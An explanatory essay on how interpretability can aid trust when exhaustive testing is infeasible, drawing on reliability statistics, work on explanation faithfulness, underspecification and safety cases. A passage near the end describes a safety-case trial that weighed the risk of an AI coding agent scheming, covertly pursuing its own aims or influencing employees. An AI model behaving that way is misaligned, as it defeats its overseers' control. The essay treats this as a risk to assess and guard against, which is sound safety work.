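# Why and when interpretability aids trust in systems that cannot be fully tested

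## Systems that cannot be fully tested, and ways of understanding them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability, roughly, as the degree to which someone can explain a system's workings, or present them to a person, in understandable terms. The definition was written for machine learning, in which systems acquire their behaviour from data. Much of the interest in interpretability arises because automated systems, from industrial controllers to large neural networks, meet more situations than anyone can test beforehand, and their written goals leave out things that people care about. One proposed remedy is to let a domain expert look at how the system decides. This expert, such as an operator, doctor or engineer, knows the task but may know nothing about machine learning. The hope is that they will notice bad behaviour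 that nobody wrote a test for.

We can introduce the vocabulary with a simple machine, a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. A motor pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Four numbers describe the situation at any instant: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller is the rule that turns those four numbers into a push. In reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by rewarding the results of its actions, this rule is usually called a "policy".

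The specification is the written statement of what the system should do, including any reward or penalty used in training. The cart's specification might award one point for every instant at which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is on the track. A fault is a flaw in how the system decides, whether or not it has caused a visible failure yet. Suppose the controller pushes the wrong way whenever the cart is near the left end of the track and moving fast. This is a fault even if nobody has seen the pole fall because every trial so far began in the middle.

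Software faults can stay hidden for a long time. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each produced errors only about once every 5,000 years of running.

### Where testing runs out

The obvious way to find every fault is to try every input, and this nearly works for the cart. If an engineer divides each of the four variables into 100 levels, there are 100⁴, or 10⁸, states to check, and a computer that checks a thousand a second needs a little over a day. For a plant controller that reads 50 sensors, dividing each reading into only 10 levels gives 10⁵⁰ combinations. Checking them at a billion a second would take more than 10²³ times the present age of the universe.

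Even the cart's 10⁸ checks leave gaps between the levels. An engineer who load-tests a steel beam can usually assume that a slightly smaller load is also safe. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software testers cannot assume such continuity, because particular, non-obvious combinations of events trigger software failures. Someone also has to decide whether the output was right for each state, which can take longer than running the program.

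The alternative is to sample. Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of all trials, and the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen n passes and no failures, and who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, needs n to be so large that a controller with failure rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

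(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Showing that a controller fails less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million.

That much testing is practical for the cart. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, shows that it is infeasible for an aircraft. The paper considers a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once,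 they would still wait 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Even these waits are too short, because a single observed failure is very weak statistical evidence, and meeting the 95% standard above would triple them.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of shortening the testing time. One is to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to the debugging record of a real program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. Three mediocre versions can make a very reliable system if they fail independently. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together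 far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

The same calculation requires less testing time when the tolerable failure rate is higher or trials are quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.32 years of testing could show that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement if it receives one input a day in use and testers can run ten inputs a second. British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, avoids the problem because it rules out assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, and separate protective equipment has to provide any further safety the plant needs.

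Self-driving cars lie between these cases. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of continuous driving. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them.

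Derek Jones, a writer on software engineering, called the 400 years "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers, calculating that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years (Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). His arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large would already be in public use. Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence, but it comes from the areas where the cars already operate, and nobody had it when deciding whether to let them start.

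Any amount of mileage is evidence about the future only if future conditions resemble those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test inputs must be statistically representative of the inputs in operation, and that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment. An operating system that is dependable at one site can be troublesome at another. Strigini repeated the point in the exchange with Jones, agreeing with another engineer, Phil Koopman, that it is normally wrong to assume that a system and its use will stay the same.

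Their 1993 paper also showed how little a record without failures proves to someone with no other knowledge of the system. After t hours without a failure, that person should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. To expect a billion hours without failure, they must therefore have observed a billion such hours or have good reasons for confidence from outside the test. Understanding how the system works could be one such reason.

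### Uncertainty and incompleteness

These calculations all depend on someone being able to tell a failure from a success. Butler and Finelli note that software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification, which limits mathematical proof as well as testing. A proof can cover all 10⁵⁰ inputs at once, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so any mismatch between that description and the world remains.

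Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish uncertainty, which people can quantify, from incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors may be off, but engineers can say by how much and how often, and can reason formally about the error. Incompleteness is a gap in the specification or the list of tests, and nobody can express its effect as a probability. Their example is a clinical system that optimises a patient's cholesterol, but whose objective omits whether the patient will keep to the treatment. More cholesterol data would make the system's predictions more accurate but would not fill the gap. The cart's specification has a gap too. It awards points for an upright pole but does not limit how violently the motor may jerk the cart, so a controller could earn a perfect score until the jerking breaks the machine.

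Incompleteness remains distinct from uncertainty even if someone attaches a number to a hunch, such as a 5% chance that the specification has left something out. The number may help with insurance, but a tester cannot use it to design a test because it does not identify the missing item. Clean trials will not lower it either while they are scored against the same incomplete specification. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that for complex tasks the whole system is "almost never completely testable", and they base their case for interpretability on incompleteness rather than on uncertainty.

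### Three routes to understanding

Some systems are readable by construction, meaning that the actual decision rule is short and plain enough to read, such as an equation, a few rules or a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions). For the cart, such a controller might push right whenever the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is positive, and left otherwise. Engineers can search for such a rule directly or get it by distillation, which is training a simpler model to imitate a more complex one.

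When a system is opaque, as a large neural network is, a separate method can produce an after-the-fact explanation of its decisions. The explanation may be a heat map marking the words in a document that a decision supposedly depended on, or a paragraph of reasons written by a second program trained on human examples.

The remaining method is inspection of internals, which means studying a network's internal signals to learn what it represents and computes. For example, a researcher might search the cart's network for a signal that tracks the pole's angle, then alter that signal and see whether the push changes.

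All three can mislead when they are unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the system really computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers keep confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

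Better decisions by users also don't show that an explanation is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system whose heat maps highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their results would improve, even though every heat map misrepresents how the system reached its answer. That may be good enough for someone who only needs to know when to accept an answer, but it is useless to someone looking for a fault, because the heat maps would lead them to the wrong place.

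The cart's one-line rule is readable by construction and avoids the problem, since people read the same rule that the cart runs. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming this of every design labeled "inherently interpretable". Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated the weights as a direct view of the network's reasoning, but later studies cast doubt on that.

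Faithfulness is hard to check because there is no record of the system's true reasoning to compare an explanation with. Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. One common test deletes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to have a counterexample, because explanations simplify and therefore lose information, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. The measurement problem was still open six years later. According to a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

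### Trust and trustworthiness

Understanding a system matters here because it affects what people do with it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people depend on machines, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. One can occur without the other, for instance when an operator trusts the automation but has no time to switch it on.

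People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They say people base their trust on three kinds of information: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Tests provide the first kind, and interpretability is supposed to provide the second.

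Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) ties it to a stated contract, which may be accuracy, equal treatment of two groups, or anything else people want from the system. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and trust is warranted if trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test for this by measuring how much people trust the system, damaging or improving it, and measuring again. Trust is warranted to the extent that it changes with the system. If it stays the same because it came from an attractive screen design, it is unwarranted, even if the system is excellent. Reliance is easier to observe than an attitude, so in practice the sign of warranted trust is reliance that rises and falls with the system's actual performance.

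Jacovi and colleagues find two sources for such trust. People may gain it from the system's behaviour under test, but then they are really trusting the test, and the limits described above apply. Or they may gain it from the system's reasoning, if they understand the true reasoning and it agrees with what they already believe to be sound reasoning on the task. Domain experts are so important to the proposal because a layman can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist's task and still have no grounds for trusting it, since he has nothing to compare it with.

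### How researchers measure whether interpretability helps

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do. At the most demanding level, experts perform real tasks or shortened versions of them. For example, doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanation, and the researcher counts the errors they catch. This directly tests whether the explanation serves its purpose, but it is slow and expensive. A fair comparison also needs a baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. When the task is to find faults, the experimenter also needs to know how many there are. Some experimenters therefore plant faults in the system so that they can score the search.

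At the middle level, people without special training do simplified tasks. A participant may be given an input and an explanation and asked to predict what the system will do, whether or not the system is right. Or the participant may also be shown the output and asked what change to the input would change it. Volunteers are inexpensive and easy to find, and the experimenter can control the conditions, for example by setting a time limit. Such a study cannot by itself establish that a person who predicts a toy system well would also catch a dangerous decision in a hospital or a chemical plant.

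The least expensive level of evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a measurable stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and shows that a new method does better on it, or that the method performs the task better while keeping to a form that counts as readable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, and they list which stand-ins suit which real applications as an open problem. A tree with ten branches is surely easier to read than one with a thousand, but only an experiment with operators can show whether an operator who reads it will notice that it pushes the wrong way near the left end of the track.

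## Why understanding might supply what tests cannot

The hope that an operator who reads a controller will notice a fault nobody wrote a test for rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The specification is incomplete: it leaves out things that people care about.
2. Tests check only what someone thought to write down.
3. A domain expert knows more about acceptable behaviour than anyone has written down.
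4. When the decision rule is visible, the expert can apply that knowledge to whole regions of input at once, rather than to one case at a time.

If all four hold, an expert who can see the rule may catch faults that testers would miss. Doshi-Velez and Kim state the first two more or less outright. The other two are implicit in their conclusion that when a system can explain its reasoning, people can check that reasoning against criteria they cannot quantify.

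### Gaps in the specification

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a specification is incomplete. In science, the goal is knowledge, and nobody can fully state in advance what would count as having it. In safety, nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and a system that explicitly protects some groups may still carry a bias its builders never considered. An objective may also be a stand-in for the real aim, as when a model predicts engine failures for an engineer who wants to build a better car. Finally, two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may conflict, and people have to settle these conflicts case by case.

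These situations do not all support the argument equally well. Seeing the rule may expose faults such as a hidden bias or a poor stand-in. But when privacy conflicts with accuracy, there may be no fault to find, and someone has to choose between them.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is sceptical about much of the field, but he traces the demand for interpretability to a similar source, a mismatch between the score a model is trained to achieve and what matters when it is used. For example, a hiring algorithm should serve productivity, ethics and the law, but developers usually cannot optimise for the last two directly.

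Engineers can fill a gap in a specification only after someone notices it. Once someone notices that the cart's specification sets no limit on jerking, an engineer can add a penalty with a line of code, but for a complex task nobody can tell when the last gap has been closed. The premise therefore holds very widely, though the gaps do not always matter. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that people need no explanation when unacceptable results have no serious consequences, or when a problem is so well studied and validated in real use that people trust the system despite its imperfections. Their examples of systems that work without explanation are ad servers, postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

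Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also exempt advertising, and they add decisions that a person can verify or correct afterwards, such as outlining the chambers of the heart in a scan. They give less weight to a system's good record. They argue that even a very reliable self-driving car should be interpretable, because someone will need to find the reason if its vision system causes a crash. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because keeping two aircraft apart is a narrow task that can be specified almost completely, while driving through a city is not. Years of validation therefore cover more of what matters for the aircraft system than for the car.

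### What a test score leaves open

Developers usually test a machine learning model by scoring it on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. These examples share the peculiarities of the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a network that diagnosed skin lesions partly from surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Relying on the ink improved the network's score, but it would not help in a clinic where the network examines lesions before a doctor has marked them.

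Underspecification is a less obvious problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data but make decisions in different ways. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. Because the models' scores are so similar, arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which model the developers get.

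The simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. The standard model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D, the number of days a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.2 a day. Then β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit the data, but the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. Early case counts can't distinguish the two pairs, but a doctor who knows how long patients stay infectious can tell which is right by looking at D. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists who advise governments constrain their models with outside knowledge of this kind.

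Large networks behave in the same way. The researchers trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on these. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, also differing only in their random starting values, varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Language models that scored nearly equally at judging whether two sentences are similar differed widely in how closely their judgments followed the actual gender balance of occupations.

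These results show that a model that does well on everything people measure won't necessarily do well on what they don't measure. A good score only narrows the field to a set of models, and chance determines which of them people get. Examining how the models decide lets people choose deliberately, and doing so may sacrifice little accuracy. Rudin and colleagues argue that when many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be readable, and they have found it useful to build several readable models and let domain experts pick.

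D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which probe a model on inputs chosen to reveal a particular behaviour, and training methods that build in the required behaviour. For a known worry, such as a new camera, a stress test is surely the better tool, since it measures how large the problem is. But someone has to think of the camera first. Underspecification also makes reading a model more work, because a retrained model can score the same as the old one but decide differently, so an expert's approval of one version does not carry over to the next.

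### What an expert can add

The cart's one-line rule uses only the pole's angle and angular velocity, not the cart's position. An engineer who notices this knows, without running any trials, that the controller will never act to keep the cart away from the ends of the track. This holds for all 10⁸ states of the test grid and the gaps between them, whereas short trials that start in the middle might never expose the problem.

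*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a real omission of this sort. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. If the formula were public and readable, they could see what was missing. A tester could find the same gap by varying the seriousness of the crime and seeing that the score doesn't change, but would have to suspect the gap first.

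The argument is more vulnerable where it relies on what experts know, because when a model and an expert disagree, either may be wrong. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study based on interviews with people who build models in industry, reports that they had to judge for themselves whether a mismatch came from a flaw in the model or from a mistaken human expectation. One interviewee had hesitated to offer explanations in health care at all, fearing that people would read cause and effect into them.

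Sometimes the disagreement is useful whichever side is wrong. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms she compared on a fixed set of data differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how the data were produced, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. This is a participant's account of one project, with no comparison team that worked without reading the results, but it shows one way understanding could improve a system.

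In other cases, nobody knows enough to judge a model by reading it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Each was a weighted sum, which is about as easy to read as a model can be. They performed similarly on British test subjects, but that performance was only weakly related to how well they did on people from other backgrounds (a correlation of 0.135). The models differed in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used, and it is hard to tell which variant in such a cluster is the cause. A geneticist reading the weights would have had little basis for preferring one model to another. Reading helps in the epidemic example because the doctor knows what D ought to be.

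Size also matters because, in Lipton's strictest sense, a model is transparent only if a person can take its inputs and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A deep decision tree or a weighted sum of thousands of terms fails that standard, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than either. Even single parts of a model can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. So seeing a model's rule lets an expert judge whole regions of input only when the rule is short and its terms mean what they seem to mean. An explanation of a single decision, such as why a bank turned down one applicant, gives the expert only one more case.

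### Whether reliability is enough

Some critics accept all of this about tests but deny that anyone needs to understand how a model works internally. Lipton observes that if trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted and interpretability serves no purpose. The philosopher Alex John London made the fullest case for this view in medicine, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without a settled account of why it works. Because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, London argues that verifying a result can matter more than explaining it. A hospital that insists on explanations may end up with a less accurate tool and worse care.

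Doshi-Velez and Kim concede part of this when they exempt well-validated systems from the need for interpretability. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which proposes ways for developers to support their claims, likewise gives interpretability less weight when a model has a sufficient track record.

The analogy with drugs has limits, though. A good clinical trial measures something close to what patients care about, such as pain or survival, whereas a score on held-out data measures agreement with labels. Two packets of aspirin also contain the same molecule, but two training runs of the same network can produce different ways of deciding. And as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, many AI products depend on a model that belongs to another company, which may update it without notice. A hospital may therefore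 end up using a different version from the one it tested. London's argument is strongest where someone has run the equivalent of a clinical trial on the version in use and measured the outcomes that matter. It gives much less support to a system that has only a benchmark score.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it. They call this position computational reliabilism. The signs of a reliable process include validation, robustness checks, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. None of these requires the doctor to follow the calculation. People trust thermometers and laboratory tests on much the same basis.

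Underspecification makes this harder to apply to trained models. The 50 image classifiers all came from one process, and their results were extremely consistent on the standard test but diverged on pixelated pictures. Reliability therefore has to be established for each model and for the conditions in which people will use it, which brings back the problem of deciding what to test. Durán and Jongsma also argue that a trustworthy result does not by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, because someone still has to deliberate about what is desirable. That deliberation draws on the sort of knowledge that specifications leave out.

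### Whether the word means anything definite

Lipton complains that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He found them pursuing trust, causal knowledge, good performance in new situations, useful information and fairness under the same name, and he warned that claims about interpretability may therefore have a "quasi-scientific character". People are not a clear standard to imitate either, because they give reasons for their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision.

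The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020), arguing that people generally want interpretability as a means to some other end, such as justified belief or freedom from discrimination, and can often reach that end without it. For instance, an auditor who suspects that a lender's model discriminates can compare its decisions across groups of applicants without examining its inner workings.

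The objection that interpretability is vague has a fairly good answer. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that we should ask to whom a system is interpretable, since the answer depends on that person's role and goals. An experiment can then test whether a particular operator, given a particular display of the controller's rule, can find the faults in that rule.

As Krishnan points out, when people can name what they want, a direct check will usually serve them better than inspecting the model. But an auditor compares only the groups she has thought of, and the argument from incompleteness concerns the ones she hasn't. Reading a model's rules can lead her to suspect a fault, and she can then run an ordinary test to measure how often it occurs and how much harm it does.

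### Readable models and explained ones

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, experts should read the model itself rather than a separate explanation of it. An after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

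Agreement on outputs is not enough either, because an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions from entirely different information. Rudin's example is an investigation of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. Its journalists fitted a simple model to the program's scores, found that race was a factor in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that never uses race directly could produce the same pattern. She argues that the approximation did not settle whether COMPAS depends on race and that nobody outside the company can tell, though she does not claim that COMPAS is fair.

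Explanations can also be accurate but give too little information. A heat map over a photograph shows which parts of the image a network uses but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two such maps for one picture of a dog, one for the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other for the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same. An engineer looking for a fault then has to troubleshoot two models, the original and the explanation.

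An explanation fitted to most of a model's decisions is least likely to be right about the rare ones, and faults that survive testing are likely to be among those. When the aim is to find faults, this weakens the argument that every useful account simplifies and that a simplification with known errors can still guide a search.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of opaque models, that greater accuracy requires them, at least for data in which each variable means something by itself, such as age or number of past arrests. Three rules that use only age and past crimes predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. A longer form is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

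The evidence is thinner for images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have the advantage there, but point out that some networks built to show intermediate steps, for instance by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, classify images without losing accuracy. That work does not extend to the large language models that now write software and carry out long tasks, and no one has built a readable model of comparable ability. For those systems, the options are to explain outputs after the fact or to inspect the internals. Where a readable model does exist, Rudin and colleagues say it lets users decide whether to trust the system, and users may well decide not to.

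### Writing the argument into a safety case

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which could include an argument of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Lee and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. In a classical safety case, engineers build the system to a precise specification, and much of the evidence shows that the system meets it.

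Machine learning complicates this because developers often use it where there is no clear, pre-defined specification to check against, as Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) write in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*. They find that explanation methods have a valuable role in a safety case but are not sufficient to assure safety.

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) turned the idea into a reusable template, which Burr and Leslie (2021) explain in *Ethical Assurance*. The template's top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable, in a stated sense, in its intended context. Each project specifies the model, the sense and the context. "Interpretable" may mean that the model is transparent, or that a separate method explains its individual outputs. The context includes the setting,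 the time and the audience. The project team must first ask why it needs interpretability at all, which is a practical answer to Lipton's complaint.

According to Ward's companion guide in *Interpretability requirements*, developers mostly need to understand the model's overall logic so that they can predict and correct bad behaviour, while end users mostly need reasons for individual decisions. Needs also differ between a team that must account for accidents afterwards and one that must prevent every accident.

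Burr and Leslie object that the template justifies interpretability only by its contribution to safety, and so leaves out its connection to other values such as informed consent. The template is also in some tension with the argument from incompleteness, because a safety case favours requirements that trace back to an identified hazard, while the best reason for letting an expert read the model is that some hazards are unidentified. A team can still claim that an expert reviewed the rule and found nothing unacceptable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how good experts are at finding faults.

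Safety cases have critics too. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some of the objections but take seriously the risk of confirmation bias, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe may overlook signs that it isn't. They add that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth their cost, because this is very hard to measure.

A newer worry is that a safety case may exist without anybody understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point to pressure to release systems quickly and to documents that AI has written, which can look coherent with no human understanding behind them. They propose that whoever decides on a deployment should sign a statement of personal understanding and support it with evidence. The statement covers the safety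 argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. For each, the decision-maker has to show five abilities:

- explain: retell the formal argument as a coherent story in their own words;
- reason: trace how the main claims follow from the evidence;
- predict: say what would happen to the argument if a piece of evidence weakened or the use changed;
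- challenge: come up with plausible objections, and spot simplifications that carry too much weight;
- revise: say how the argument would have to change to support the decision, and whether that is feasible.

The suggested tests include defending the case without a computer and responding to an AI-written argument that is plausible but logically flawed. Decision-makers may rely on other people's understanding if they say where they do so and why it is justified. They also list what they do not understand and note whether the decision depends on each item.

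A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on an invented company whose robots work alongside people. The company wanted an AI agent to write its product code, and the team considered the risk that the agent would scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. They could not make a convincing case for the deployment as first proposed, so they widened the system to include more safeguards and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in further controls and evidence. When they compared their argument with guidance on human insiders, they also found that they had overlooked the possibility that the AI could influence employees. The argument from incompleteness predicts gaps of this kind, and the team found them by trying to understand.

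The trial shows less about whether the five abilities matter. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for them but have not yet given the tests to anyone. A decision-maker could also pass without knowing much about how the AI model works, because they may record an internal mechanism as something they don't understand and don't need to. Researchers could check directly whether the abilities matter by planting a flaw in a safety case and seeing whether people who pass the tests find it more often than people who fail.

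## What inspection can and cannot guarantee

An expert who reads a rule and finds nothing wrong has given an opinion, but sometimes reading a rule yields a proof, which covers every situation, including untested ones. We can explain how such a proof works and what it depends on with a machine even simpler than the cart.

Let x be the error in the temperature of a tank, in degrees above its target. Left alone, the error grows by 20% at every step. A controller measures x and applies a correction u, so that

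x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t).

The controller's rule is u = −0.5x. Substituting it gives x(t+1) = 0.7x(t), so after t steps the error is 0.7ᵗ times its initial value. The error therefore shrinks towards zero from every starting point. An error of 100 degrees falls below 1 degree in 13 steps.

No finite set of tests could establish that the controller works from every starting point, because a different controller could behave identically in all of them and fail from the next starting point. A single trial would be enough for someone who already knew that each step multiplies x by a constant, but that knowledge comes from reading the rule.

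Real heaters and coolers have a maximum power. Suppose u can't go below −1 or above 1. The rule then works as before while x is between −2 and 2. Above 2, the controller pushes as hard as it can and x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1, which we can rewrite as

x(t+1) − 5 = 1.2(x(t) − 5).

The gap between x and 5 therefore grows by 20% at each step. From 4.9, the error falls slowly at first and is below 2 after 19 steps. From 5.1, it keeps rising. Negative errors behave symmetrically, so the proof now holds only when |x| is below 5. A tester who started every trial between −4 and 4 would see no failures.

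Now suppose the power is unlimited again, but the engineer measured the tank badly and the uncorrected error grows by 60% at each step. Then x(t+1) = 1.6x(t) − 0.5x(t) = 1.1x(t), so the error grows unless it starts at exactly zero. The rule and the algebra were correct, but the model of the tank was wrong. Short trials might miss this too, since an error of 0.01 takes 49 steps to reach 1.

The engineer can guard against some of this by leaving the growth factor as an unknown, a. Each step then multiplies the error by a − 0.5, so the error shrinks whenever a is between −0.5 and 1.5. The engineer only has to confirm by measurement that a is below 1.5, not that it is exactly 1.2. But the proof covers only this rule and the one specified property, within stated limits and given a correct model of the world. It doesn't cover whether zero is the right target or whether constant corrections wear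 out the heater. A safety case would need separate evidence for each condition on the proof.

### Letting a computer do the reading

A person can do the algebra to check a one-line rule, but checking a decision tree with dozens of branches takes software. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an early method for producing controllers that software can check. VIPER distils a trained neural network into a decision tree. It runs the tree, uses the network to label each situation that arises with the action the network would have taken, and trains a new tree on all the examples collected so far. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm, which keeps the trees small.

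One of their tests was a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a bouncing ball in play. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (branching points and end points) that had a perfect average score over 50 games. The researchers then tried to prove that it never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from the ball's new position.

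The check expressed the physics of the game, the tree, and the opposite of the desired property as one set of linear inequalities. A general-purpose solver then searched for numbers that satisfy all of them. Any such numbers describe a game that the tree loses, so if the solver proves that none exist, the tree never loses.

The solver found a losing game, which 50 perfect games had not revealed. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and can miss it. The researchers could repair this fault because they could read the tree. They found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad and added a branch at the top to override it. They ran the solver again, and it proved that no losing games remained. Each check took less than five seconds.

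The original network did not lose from that starting position, so distillation had introduced the fault. This is only weak evidence that the original network was reliable, because the researchers could not know whether it would lose from some other position.

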